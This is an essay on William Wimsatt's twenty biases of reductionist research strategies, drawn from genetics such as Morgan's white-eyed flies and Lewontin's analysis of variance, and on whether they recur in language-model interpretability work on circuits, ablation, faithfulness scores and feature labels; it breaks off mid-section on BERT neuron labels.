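# Biases of reductionist research strategies in biology and their counterparts in the interpretability of language models

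## Explaining a whole by its parts in genetics and in language models

A reductionist research strategy explains how a system behaves by taking it apart, studying the parts, and putting the results back together. Geneticists work this way, as do researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal components. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt argued from 1980 onwards that researchers who use such strategies predictably overestimate the role of the parts and underestimate that of the surroundings. *Reductionism and its heuristics* (Wimsatt, 2006) lists twenty of these errors, with nearly all the examples taken from biology and psychology. Nobody appears to have checked each entry against interpretability research, so a parallel between the two sciences has to rest on experiments in each.

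A reductionist researcher breaks a complex system into parts, analyses the parts in isolation, and then recombines them, along with the explanations of what each one does, into an account of some aspect of the whole. Philosophers of science call this decomposition and recomposition. It is a heuristic, a way of solving problems that takes little effort and often works but is not guaranteed to. Wimsatt uses "bias" to mean a systematic error that a heuristic produces in certain kinds of case, without implying prejudice or carelessness.

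### Mendel's factors and the chromosomes

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that affects one or more traits, which are observable characteristics such as eye colour. Alleles are the variant forms of a gene. The *white* gene of the fruit fly *Drosophila*, for example, encodes a protein that helps transport the raw materials of eye pigment inside the cell, as *More than meets the eye* explains. Normal flies have red eyes, and flies with no working allele of the gene have white eyes. *No apparent role for the Wari insulator in transcriptional regulation* describes other alleles that produce eye colours from pale yellow to almost red.

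An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries, at all its genes or at the few under study. Its environment is everything outside it that affects it, including temperature, food, predators, and other members of its species. Fitness is how well an organism can be expected to survive and reproduce in a given environment, so it is a relation between the organism and its environment rather than a property of the organism alone.

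Gregor Mendel inferred in the 1860s, from the ratios of traits in crossed pea plants, that parents pass on discrete factors. Nobody knew what these factors were or where to find them. In 1902 Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton each proposed that chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus, carry them. They had little evidence for this; Wimsatt, using a list by the philosopher Lindley Darden, counts only three matches between chromosomes and factors that anyone could have known at the time: both stay distinct instead of blending, both come in pairs, and both halve in number when egg and sperm cells form. But the proposal led to predictions. For instance, organisms have far more traits than chromosomes, so each chromosome must carry many factors, and factors on the same chromosome should pass to the offspring together. That would contradict Mendel's rule that factors assort independently.

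Thomas Hunt Morgan, at Columbia University, doubted the theory until a single white-eyed male appeared in a culture of red-eyed flies. *Sex Limited Inheritance in Drosophila* (Morgan, 1910) reports that crossing this male with its red-eyed sisters produced 1,237 red-eyed offspring and three white-eyed males, which Morgan attributed to further mutation and set aside. When the red-eyed offspring were bred with each other, they produced 2,459 red-eyed females, 1,011 red-eyed males, 782 white-eyed males and no white-eyed females.

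In modern terms, females have two X chromosomes and males have one, which comes from the mother. The *white* gene sits on the X, and one working allele is enough for red eyes. The first-generation daughters had a white-eye X from their father and a red-eye X from their mother. They passed the white-eye X to about half their sons, who had white eyes because they had no second X to mask it. Their daughters all had red eyes because each got a red-eye X from her own father. Morgan used a different notation but also assumed that the eye-colour factor and the sex factor are inherited together. Four further predictions about crosses were correct. Morgan also crossed the original male with some of its daughters and got 88 white-eyed females among 435 offspring, which showed that females can have white eyes.

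White-eyed flies made up 18% of the second generation, but the scheme predicts 25%. Morgan did not address the difference. Wimsatt notes in a footnote on gene mapping that differences in fitness between genotypes distort such ratios, which may have happened here.

Once a factor had been tied to a chromosome, geneticists could study how factors are arranged along it. Paired chromosomes sometimes exchange segments when egg and sperm cells form, and Morgan supposed that an exchange separates two factors more often the farther apart they are. Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, used this idea to measure the distances between factors in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (1913). He took the distance between two factors to be the proportion of offspring that showed a new combination of them. If three factors lie in the order A, B, C, the distance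 from A to C should equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The measurements fitted a linear arrangement and established the order of the factors, but they were not exact, because two exchanges between the same pair of factors cancel out and go undetected.

The recomposed account explains why whole flies inherit certain traits together and how often those traits are inherited separately. Evidence unrelated to eye colour also supported it. By the time of *Localization of the hereditary material in the germ cells* (1915), geneticists had studied over one hundred mutant characters in *Drosophila*, and these fell into four groups, matching the fly's four pairs of chromosomes. Later work tied genes to visible bands on the chromosomes and then to particular sites in the DNA.

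### A circuit in a language model

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a neural network in much the same terms. Researchers break the network into components, form hypotheses about what each one does and how they interact, and then test the hypotheses.

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, the logit, for every token that might come next. Each input token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers. Layer after layer then adds further vectors to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. Two kinds of component add to it:

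- An attention head moves information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. A set of weights, the attention pattern, fixes which tokens it takes information from. Several heads work in parallel in each layer.
- An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) is a bank of simple units, or neurons, that transforms the stream at each token separately.

An activation is the number or vector that a component produces on a particular input. Activations change from one prompt to the next, while the model's parameters stay the same.

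It is less obvious in a network than in a fly what should count as a part. Heads and neurons are parts in the engineer's sense, but Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and that heads do too. Many researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or sometimes a single unit, that researchers take to represent one concept. To find features without choosing the concepts beforehand, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum:

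x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector, and the d's are a learned dictionary of directions, usually many more than x has dimensions. The a's are the strengths of the features on this input, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero. A researcher can then label a feature by looking up the texts on which it is strong.

Whether features make better parts than neurons depends on the test. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), human raters found sparse features significantly more interpretable than neurons. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether features correspond to the variables in a causal account of a task, using *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons on this test. For explaining how a model works, it matters more that the parts correspond to causal variables than that people find them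 interpretable.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular task. The standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of continuing a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, which is tiny by current standards. They generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but this test is lenient because it compares only two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on the task is 79.7%.

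The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. They describe its work as a three-step algorithm that finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the end of the prompt, other heads use that signal to steer attention away from both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

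They found these heads by intervening on the model. Two kinds of intervention are common in the field, and the first, ablation, removes a component's contribution. The crude version sets the component's activation to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the activation's usual value. Wang and colleagues therefore preferred mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. These prompts kept the original templates but used three unrelated names in each sentence, so that no name was the right answer. The average then keeps the grammar but loses the information about who gave what to whom.

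Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. Researchers run the model on the Mary and John sentence, run it again on the same sentence with other names, insert one head's activation from the second run into the first, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, that head was carrying information the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues used a refined version, which patches only chosen paths between components, to work backwards from the output to the heads that write the name, then to the heads that influence those, and then one step further. Mueller and colleagues note, as an argument for patching from real inputs, that the component only takes values it would actually have. They also point out that the choice of second input largely defines the task. Swapping in a random name, for example, measures how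 the model picks the right name over a random one.

### Scoring the reassembled parts

Recomposition in circuit research means running the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated, and comparing the result with the full model. The usual score is faithfulness. In the notation of Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, it is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

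G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. m measures performance on the task, usually as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, averaged over many prompts. Suppose the full model scores m(G) = 4.0, the empty circuit m(∅) = 0.5 and the circuit m(C) = 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the full model's improvement over the empty circuit.

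f has no fixed limits, so it can't be read as a percentage of a whole. If the circuit scored 4.7 in the same example, f would be 1.2. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small. f is negative when a circuit does worse than the empty baseline. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for arithmetic in a Llama model, tested it on a task about which object is in which box, and got −0.17.

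Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, but they compared its logit difference with the full model's 3.56 without subtracting a baseline, so their figure equals f only if the empty circuit scores zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes in the ablation method can shift the score considerably. Because f is measured on a particular set of prompts, a circuit with a high score can still fail on new ones.

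### The method and the claim

Explaining a whole by its parts does not commit anyone to the view that only parts are real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) separates the ontological idea that an organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions from the methodological idea that biologists do best to investigate at the lowest possible level. Neither straightforwardly entails the other, and even together they do not entail a third idea, that knowledge of the higher level reduces to knowledge of the lower. Similarly, a language model's output comes from arithmetic on its parameters, but that fact doesn't establish whether 26 heads are a good explanation of how it picks "Mary".

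Wimsatt defends the reductionist method but rejects the claim that a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts, which he calls "nothing-but-ism". He argues that this is true only of properties that stay the same however one cuts up, rearranges and regroups the parts. Mass, energy, momentum and charge qualify, but as far as he can tell few if any others do, since even the stability of a pile of rocks depends on how the rocks are arranged. Attention heads partly meet the condition. The outputs of heads in the same layer are added together, so the order of those heads makes no difference, but order across layers matters a great deal because the name mover heads work on the outputs of earlier heads.

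Explaining most properties of a whole depends in large part on how its parts are organised, and scientists still need to refer to the whole after a successful reduction. Wimsatt adds that this need is even greater when a reduction fails, since scientists then have no other way to organise the phenomena. The history of the chromosome theory supports him on a related point, because biologists used traits to make predictions about chromosomes, as well as the reverse. He still thinks that scientists should take systems apart because, according to a review of his collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, starting out as a reductionist reveals how much organisation matters.

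Wimsatt's biases come from the decision to draw a boundary around a system and look inside it, so we should expect even careful researchers with good instruments to have them. Researchers study both fruit flies and language models in this way, though the two have little else in common. The method is worth keeping, so it is useful to know which errors follow from it and whether they appear in both sciences.

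## Why reductionist heuristics err in one direction

Wimsatt argues that reductionist strategies produce errors in a consistent direction because of what researchers choose to simplify, and that anyone who understands the strategies can predict that direction. Averaging over enough studies would remove random errors, which sometimes overstate and sometimes understate the importance of a system's parts, but it does not remove errors that all go the same way. Ten studies may therefore agree only because they share a flaw.

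### Six properties of heuristics

The argument rests on an account of heuristics in general. Wimsatt thinks that they all share six properties, without claiming (or caring) that these amount to a definition:

1. A heuristic does not guarantee a correct solution, or any solution. Valid deduction from true premises must end in a true conclusion, but someone can apply a heuristic correctly to correct information and still get a wrong answer.
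2. It costs less than the procedure it replaces, in memory, computation or some other limited resource.
3. Its errors are systematic rather than random.
4. It replaces the original problem with a different but related one.
5. It is good for some purposes and may be bad for others.
6. It usually descends from another heuristic, so heuristics come in families.

Wimsatt first made the points about guarantees, effort and systematic error in 1980, while trying to explain why leading theorists had built faulty models of group selection (evolutionary change through differences in the survival or reproduction of whole groups). Wimsatt added the point about replacing the problem in 1985, at Robert McCauley's suggestion, the point about purposes in a 1989 paper with James Griesemer, and the point about families in 2006.

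A computer scientist once told Wimsatt that a heuristic is just an algorithm that nobody has yet proved correct. The example was alpha-beta pruning, a way for chess programs to skip branches of their search, which people used for years before someone proved that it never discards the best move. Wimsatt grants that in a deterministic world one could keep adding conditions to a rule until it was certain to work. But the list of conditions might be very long, with no unifying principle, and the rule would take a lot of effort to apply.

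The number of biases in Wimsatt's catalogue means little, because related heuristics can be counted separately or as one. Douglas Lenat counted about sixty heuristics in his theorem-proving program where Wimsatt saw a single heuristic with slightly different conditions of use. Someone else could presumably divide Wimsatt's twenty biases into fifty or merge them into five.

### Errors with a direction

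Wimsatt claims that heuristics err systematically. A heuristic tends to fail in certain classes of case and not in others. Someone who knows how it works should be able to predict which, and may also see how to repair it. Where errors can have a direction, they tend to go in a particular one. The results may also carry traces, or "footprints", that let a reader identify the heuristic behind them. Chance can still play some part in any given failure.

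Wimsatt's *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error* illustrates predictable failure with the goldtail moth caterpillar. The caterpillar moves towards light, which in spring leads it to the new leaves at the top of the plant. An experimenter who knows this can build a T-shaped maze with a light at one end and leaves at the other, and the caterpillar will head away from its food.

Sturtevant's method of mapping chromosomes shows all five features at once. Let r₁ be the proportion of offspring with a new combination of factors A and B, and r₂ the proportion with a new combination of B and C. If exchanges in the two stretches of chromosome are independent, A and C come out newly combined only when one pair recombines and the other does not:

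r₍AC₎ = r₁(1 − r₂) + r₂(1 − r₁) = r₁ + r₂ − 2r₁r₂

With r₁ = 0.1 and r₂ = 0.2, the direct measurement from A to C gives 0.26, although the two shorter distances add up to 0.30. With r₁ = 0.01 and r₂ = 0.02, the shortfall is only 0.0004. So the method works for factors that are close together and fails for distant ones, and it always underestimates the distance. Adding up many short distances removes most of the error. Geneticists can also infer from the shortfall that some double exchanges went undetected, and according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they used the pattern of failure to build a better model.

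This error runs in one direction, but it has nothing to do with neglecting the environment. Wimsatt needs a further argument about where the errors of reductionist methods come from to show that these methods are biased towards the parts.

### Solving a different problem

A heuristic makes a problem easier by changing it, and the answer to the new problem may not answer the old one. Wimsatt's main example is the study of heredity. Until the early twentieth century, a theory of heredity was supposed to explain both how an organism develops its traits and how it passes them on. Morgan's group explained transmission in great detail but offered no account of how genes produce traits. In 1909, Morgan himself had complained about this gap in Mendel's theory. The group's three best-known critics, William Bateson, William Castle and Richard Goldschmidt, all tried to bring the development of traits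 back into the theory of heredity.

In 1922, Hermann Muller gave a proper defence of studying transmission, the narrower problem, separately. He pointed out that mutations that disrupt a fly in radically different ways are equally heritable, so the causal path from parent to offspring must be distinct from the path from gene to trait. This did not justify the belief, which some geneticists held for a while, that transmission genetics had solved the whole problem of heredity. François Jacob and Jacques Monod began to explain the other half, how genes produce traits, with their work on the lac operon, a set of bacterial genes that the cell switches on when it needs to digest lactose.

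Heuristics save effort by changing the problem, which Wimsatt accepts as long as researchers don't forget the change and claim to have solved the original. Researchers who study language models can make the same mistake, though Wimsatt does not discuss their work. For example, Wang and colleagues compare the right name with one wrong name. This is an easier problem than completing the sentence, and GPT-2 small does much better on it. A circuit could perfectly explain the model's results on the comparison without explaining why the model fails to complete the sentence correctly as often as it does.

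### The three-step argument

Wimsatt derives the direction of the bias from three premises.

The first is that a researcher begins by choosing, isolating or constructing a system to analyse, which divides the world under study, W, into that system, S, and its environment, E:

{W → [S, E]}

The second is what the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. Any real system is too complex to study in full, so researchers have to simplify. They select some properties and objects, treat the relations between them as simpler than they are, and decide which variables to control or randomise.

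The third is that a reductionist wants to understand the system through its parts and their interactions.

Wimsatt concludes that reductionists will simplify both the system they study and its environment, but will simplify the environment first and more severely, whether they are describing, observing, controlling, modelling or analysing it. A reductionist who began by assuming that the system was homogeneous and constant would have no parts left to analyse, yet many researchers assume this about the environment. A review in American Scientist quotes Wimsatt's view that such an asymmetry is a sign of the bias.

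**Dividing the world.** Studying anything seems to require drawing a boundary around it, but researchers often disagree about where the boundary belongs. Wimsatt asks whether memory is a property of molecules, neural circuits, whole brains, people in a society, or institutions. How much harm a bad boundary does also depends on the kind of system. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, takes up the ecologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed systems, such as an engineer's circuit, and evolved ones. Researchers can learn all they need about the parts of a composed system by studying each in isolation. The parts of an evolved system have developed together, and it may not even be obvious what they are. A language model has features of both, because engineers design its heads and layers but training jointly determines what they compute.

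Circuit research also draws two boundaries, one around the model, which leaves the prompts outside, and one around the circuit. The environment of Wang and colleagues' circuit includes both the prompts and the other 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

The need to simplify is clear for a living organism, but it also applies to a language model, even though a researcher can read every parameter and record every activation exactly. If a circuit can include or omit each of 144 attention heads, there are 2¹⁴⁴ candidate circuits, or about 2 × 10⁴³, before counting connections or MLP blocks. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, nearly all of them gibberish. Researchers therefore have to select both which components inside the model to study and which inputs to give it.

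We can't say from the premise alone how severe the simplification has to be. That depends on the human limitations involved, which Wimsatt does not directly explore, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks. The premise also does not imply that the simplification will favor one side, since a researcher with limited time could in principle simplify both sides equally.

The direction of the errors therefore has to come from researchers' interest in parts, which is the premise most open to doubt. It is a generalisation about how researchers set priorities, and Wimsatt supports it with cases rather than a count. The main evidence for his 1980 paper was a 1978 review by the biologist Michael Wade, which showed the pattern in one field by exposing errors in the assumptions of group selection models.

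Researchers also have other reasons to simplify the environment. It is usually larger, more varied and harder to measure than the system, so a researcher with no special interest in parts might neglect it too. This weakens Wimsatt's explanation of the bias but makes the bias itself more likely, because an interest in parts and the difficulty of studying the environment both lead researchers to simplify it. Researchers who are interested in something other than parts do often simplify the system instead, as we should expect if interests determine what people simplify. A behaviourist psychologist, for instance, varies the stimuli and treats the mind as a black box, and someone who scores a language model on thousands of test questions need not look at its activations.

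### From a simple environment to too much credit

A simplified environment does not by itself lead anyone to overrate the parts. The missing step is easiest to see in a small model, which is an illustration and not Wimsatt's own. Suppose that a system's behaviour y depends on the state of one part, s, and the state of the environment, e:

y = a·s + b·e + c·s·e

The last term means that the part's effect depends on the environment. An experimenter who holds e at a fixed value e₀ and varies s will see

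y = b·e₀ + (a + c·e₀)·s

The experiment measures only the slope a + c·e₀, so it cannot separate a from c·e₀. If a = 1, c = 2 and e₀ = 1, the slope is 3. Two of those three units depend on the environment, but a researcher would naturally report that the part raises y by 3 per unit. At e = −1 the slope is −1, so the same change in the part lowers y.

If the experimenter had fixed e at −0.25, the slope would have been 0.5, which is smaller than a. So a fixed environment can make a part's effect look either larger or smaller than it is elsewhere. In both cases, though, the experimenter errs in the same direction by attributing to the part alone an effect that belongs to the part and its surroundings together. If c = 0, the slope is the same in every environment, and fixing e does not distort the estimate of the part's effect. Fixing the environment therefore creates a risk of bias, and how serious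 it is depends on how strongly the part and its surroundings interact.

The bias also depends on where the researcher draws the system's boundary. Widening the boundary turns some of what was outside into parts of the system, which the researcher then has a reason to describe carefully. Wimsatt recommends comparing results obtained with different boundaries as one of the best ways to detect the bias.

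### The catalogue of twenty

Wimsatt dates nine of the twenty entries to the 1980 paper, and the other eleven came later. The table keeps Wimsatt's five groups. The 2006 paper describes entries 14 to 18 without naming them. The name for entry 14, "deficit reification", is from *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, a forum post that compiles the biases from Wimsatt's writings and adds its author's own examples. The labels for entries 15 to 18 are plain descriptions.

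| Group | Bias | What the researcher does | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | 1. Descriptive localization | Describes a relation as if it were a property of one thing | 1980 |
| | 2. Meaning reductionism | Assumes that lower-level redescriptions change what a term means and higher-level ones do not | 1980 |
| | 3. Interface determinism | Assumes that only what crosses the system's boundary matters | 1980 |
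| | 4. Entificational anchoring | Refers everything to entities at one favoured level, such as genes | Later |
| Model-building | 5. Modelling localization | Looks for a mechanism inside the system and not between systems | 1980 |
| | 6. Contextual simplification | Simplifies the environment before the system | 1980 |
| | 7. Generalization | Improves a model by elaborating the inside, and blames the inside if it fails | 1980 |
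| Observation and experiment | 8. Focused observation | Does not record environmental variables | 1980 |
| | 9. Environmental control | Holds the environment constant and misses what depends on it | 1980 |
| | 10. Locality of testing | Tests only small disturbances or laboratory conditions | 1980 |
| | 11. Abstractive reification | Records only what all cases have in common | Later |
| | 12. Behavioral regularity | Picks well-behaved systems, which may be unusually insensitive to their surroundings | Later |
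| | 13. Articulation-of-parts coherence | Combines findings about parts studied under different conditions as if the conditions made no difference | Later |
| Functional localization | 14. Deficit reification | Takes a part's function to be whatever goes wrong without it | Later |
| | 15. One-to-one mapping | Assumes one function per part and one part per function | Later |
| | 16. Damage from the experiment | Ignores what the intervention itself did to the system | Later |
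| | 17. Misplaced ends | Mistakes a lower-level function for a higher-level end, or the system that benefits | Later |
| | 18. Wrong functional categories | Sorts functions by a mistaken idea of what the system is doing | Later |
| Other | 19. Perceptual focus | Assumes that a successful perspective can explain everything about a system | Later |
| | 20. Tool-binding | Chooses problems to suit a tool | Later |

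Some of the ideas predate their entries. For example, the deficit fallacy draws on a 1962 paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory about locating functions in the brain, and Wimsatt credits Jeffrey Schank with noting in 1991 the problem of combining parts studied under different conditions.

Wimsatt presents every entry as an application of the three-step argument to some scientific activity. This works well for entries 5 to 10, which describe the same asymmetry in modelling, observation and experiment, but less well for some others. Meaning reductionism is a view about words, and a surgeon who ignores the damage done by cutting into a brain has not obviously simplified the environment. The surgeon may well overrate the importance of the removed part by blaming its absence for the effects of the cut. This error is in the expected direction but has a different origin, so the argument explains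 only some of the list.

Mendel may have shown the bias towards regular behaviour. He worked with seven of 22 characters in peas, choosing ones that were relatively constant and insensitive to the environment so that he could score them reliably. Wimsatt suspects that this also excluded traits whose expression depends on other genes, and so made a theory that ignored such dependence look better than it was. This is Wimsatt's personal observation, so it illustrates the bias but is not strong evidence for it.

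The biases can also hide one another. A biologist who keeps the environment constant has little reason to record it. Without a record of environmental change, describing fitness as a property of a gene seems harmless. If the resulting model fails, the biologist looks for the fault in the genetics. Each step makes the others look reasonable. Wimsatt says, in a passage the forum post quotes, that such heuristics reinforce, multiply and above all hide the effects of each other's biases.

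Other philosophers have applied the idea outside the group selection dispute. Robert (2002), in *Constant Factors and Hedgeless Hedges*, applies it to developmental biology, where the usual explanation of how a complex organism develops is that it executes genetic instructions. Magnus uses it in a case study of how scientists trade one virtue of good science against another. Neither of them measures how often the biases occur.

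### Are the biases peculiar to reductionism?

The three premises also apply to methods that don't explain wholes by their parts. Wimsatt partly concedes this in a note to the third premise, where he says that the description probably covers analytic methods in general, including many that nobody would call reductionist except when they are used to study wholes and parts. For example, an economist who studies one market and treats the rest of the economy as fixed draws a boundary around that market and simplifies what is outside it more than what is inside.

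One reader of the forum post complained that a long list of ways reductionists can be biased implies that they are exceptionally biased. Another asked what the biases were relative to, since every criticism on the list was that a model was too simple. The poster replied that every approach has biases and that a bias is relative to reality. For instance, an estimate that is always slightly too high can be both accurate and biased.

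That reply seems right, because Wimsatt's claim concerns the direction of reductionists' errors and could be true even if holists made more errors or worse ones. Nobody has measured how often each group errs, so the catalogue gives no grounds for ranking the approaches. Andersen, Anjum and Rocca, in *Philosophical bias is the one bias that science cannot avoid*, argue similarly that all scientists rely on non-empirical assumptions about matters such as causality and reductionism, and that these assumptions call for critical debate because nobody can do without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a charge of systematic bias against *exclusively* reductionist strategies, which is narrower than a charge against any use of such strategies.

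If the biases belong to analysis in general, then finding one of them in both genetics and interpretability shows that both fields analyse things, which we already knew. The finding is informative only when it identifies a particular factor that researchers held fixed or ignored and shows what they got wrong as a result.

### Biases that can point either way

Wimsatt says that entries 4, 11, 19 and 20 can produce holistic biases as well as reductionist ones, depending on context. Someone who sees everything in terms of individual organisms will underrate groups, which is a reductionist error, but may also underrate genes, which is a holistic one. A forum reader made a similar objection to interface determinism, calling black-box thinking the quintessential holistic bias. Wimsatt answers that black-box thinking turns reductionist when researchers apply it in sequence, first to a system's inputs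 and outputs, then to those of each subsystem, and so on. At each stage they ignore everything about the surroundings except what crosses the boundary.

The direction of a bias therefore depends on the level, and for those four entries we can't use the catalogue to predict the direction of the error until we name the level.

A less obvious difficulty is that some entries outside the four can lead researchers to underrate a part. Under one-to-one mapping, Wimsatt mentions that biologists overlooked haemoglobin's role in transporting nitric oxide because they assumed that its function was to carry oxygen. Gregory similarly points out that when an animal loses part of its brain, what it then fails to do may be the most obvious effect without being the most important. So it is at best usually true that reductionists overrate parts.

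The list has twenty entries, several of which can err in either direction, so a critic could very likely find something in interpretability that resembles one of them. Such a resemblance is therefore only weak evidence that interpretability shares the bias.

### When a bias counts as recurring

Wimsatt gives no test for whether a bias found in one science recurs in another, but the account of systematic error suggests one. If a heuristic fails in predictable cases, in a predictable direction, and leaves traces, we can look for all three. A bias from genetics recurs in interpretability if

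- researchers in both fields make the same simplification,
- an experiment that varied what they had fixed or left out exposed an error, and
- the error gave the part too much credit.

Mean ablation holds the 118 heads outside a circuit at their average output. This closely resembles environmental control and meets the first condition, but many sound experiments also hold things constant. To show more than a resemblance, someone would have to let those heads vary, or fix them differently, and find that the original conclusion about the circuit was wrong.

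The condition on direction excludes other cases. For instance, faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method, but a shift in the score doesn't by itself show whether the circuit was previously given too much credit or too little. Sturtevant's distances also fail this condition, because they were too short for a reason unrelated to overrating a part.

The test is strict and will miss some real biases. If Wimsatt is right about focused observation and environmental control, they make reductionist researchers unlikely to run the experiments the test requires. If a finding has held up when someone varied the surroundings, that is evidence against the bias in that case, but where no one has run such an experiment, the absence of an exposed error is very weak evidence.

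A list of cases that pass the test cannot establish that errors usually overstate the importance of the parts, because only errors of that kind can pass. To establish this, researchers would also have to count the experiments in which varying a part's surroundings showed that the part mattered more than they had thought.

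## Describing a relation as a property of one part

Descriptive localization, the first bias in Wimsatt's catalogue, means describing a relational property as if it belonged to one thing alone. The standard example is treating fitness as a property of a gene or a phenotype (an organism's observable traits), when it also depends on the environment.

In a milder version, a description mentions only some of the things a relation involves. For instance, one allele is dominant over another if an organism with one copy of each shows the first allele's trait. Wimsatt notes that the same allele can be dominant over a second allele and recessive to a third, so calling it dominant without saying over which allele is incomplete.

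People often describe a relation as a property of one part without harm. The weight of a bag of flour is a relation between the flour and the Earth, but a cook can treat it as a property of the flour because the Earth is always there. This can mislead people who rely on the description when the omitted part varies.

### Two genotypes in two environments

Suppose that genotypes A and B produce these values of some trait, such as a plant's height in centimetres:

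| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Genotype B | 16 | 14 | 15 |

Someone who studies the plants only in environment 1 will credit B with an advantage of 6, and someone who uses only environment 2 will credit A with the same advantage. Someone who averages over both may conclude that genotype makes no difference, though it makes a difference of 6 in each. All three measured correctly, but they mistakenly report the result as an effect of genotype without mentioning the environment.

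Each row of the table is a norm of reaction, the set of trait values that one genotype produces across a range of environments. If the environment varies continuously, as temperature does, the norm is a curve. According to *Why does the magnitude of genotype-by-environment interaction vary?*, genotype and environment interact whenever the norms of two genotypes are not parallel. The norms in this table cross, so genotype and environment interact here.

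The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, argues that the usual statistical method for separating the influence of genes from that of environments cannot do so when norms look like this. The method, analysis of variance, splits each individual's deviation from the population mean into four parts:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

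Y is the individual's trait value and m is the population mean. G is the mean of all individuals with the same genotype, and E is the mean of all individuals in the same environment. GE is what remains for that combination of genotype and environment after adding the deviations of G and E from m, and e covers measurement error and chance.

G and E are averages over whichever individuals happen to be in the population, so the answer depends on who lives where. Suppose that A and B are equally common, both are spread across the environments in the same way, and e is zero. The analysis then gives these results for the plants above:

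| Share living in environment 1 | Total variance | From genotype | From environment | From interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 10.44 | 5.76 | 1.44 | 3.24 |
| 100% | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The share of the variance due to genotype rises from 0% to 55% to 100%, though neither genotype's response to any environment has changed. *Diversity and its causes* asks which mix of genotypes and environments should count as the standard one, and whether it should be a uniform mix, one that suits the researcher, or the one history happened to produce. The question has no obvious answer, but it doesn't arise for a norm of reaction, because a norm of reaction lists the result for each environment separately.

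The components also do not predict what would happen if someone removed a source of variation. Lewontin criticises the psychologist Arthur Jensen for describing environmental variance as what would remain if all genetic variation disappeared. In the first row of the table, the environmental variance is 4, but the variance would be 25 if every plant were A and 1 if every plant were B. Eliminating genetic differences could therefore nearly double the total variance, even though the genotype component is zero.

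Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that the analysis attributes to genotype. Jensen had argued from the high heritability of IQ that the average difference in scores between black and white Americans must be partly genetic. Lewontin replies that a trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, since otherwise inherited disorders of metabolism would be untreatable.

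Few biologists had measured norms of reaction when Lewontin wrote. *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research* suggests that the analysis of variance had contributed to this neglect. One of the few data sets came from a 1944 study of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* by Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky, who measured how well larvae with different versions of a chromosome survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5°C. Larvae with a few of the versions survived poorly at every temperature. For most versions, survival varied with temperature, and many of the survival curves crossed. Survival is a component of fitness, so a biologist who ranked these chromosomes by fitness at one temperature would have had some of them in the wrong order for another.

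### Labels and the texts behind them

Researchers label a feature from the texts on which it is strongly active, often with the help of a language model. The label depends on those texts and on the dictionary that contains the feature, as well as on a direction in the model's activations. If the label is meant to explain what the feature does in the model, it also depends on the later layers. Yet researchers say that a feature represents coffee, for example, as if this were a property of the direction alone.

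Before sparse autoencoders were used on language models, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how the choice of texts affects what single neurons appear to respond to. Their paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meanings of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences were about historical events and began with dates. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Across four collections of text, the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

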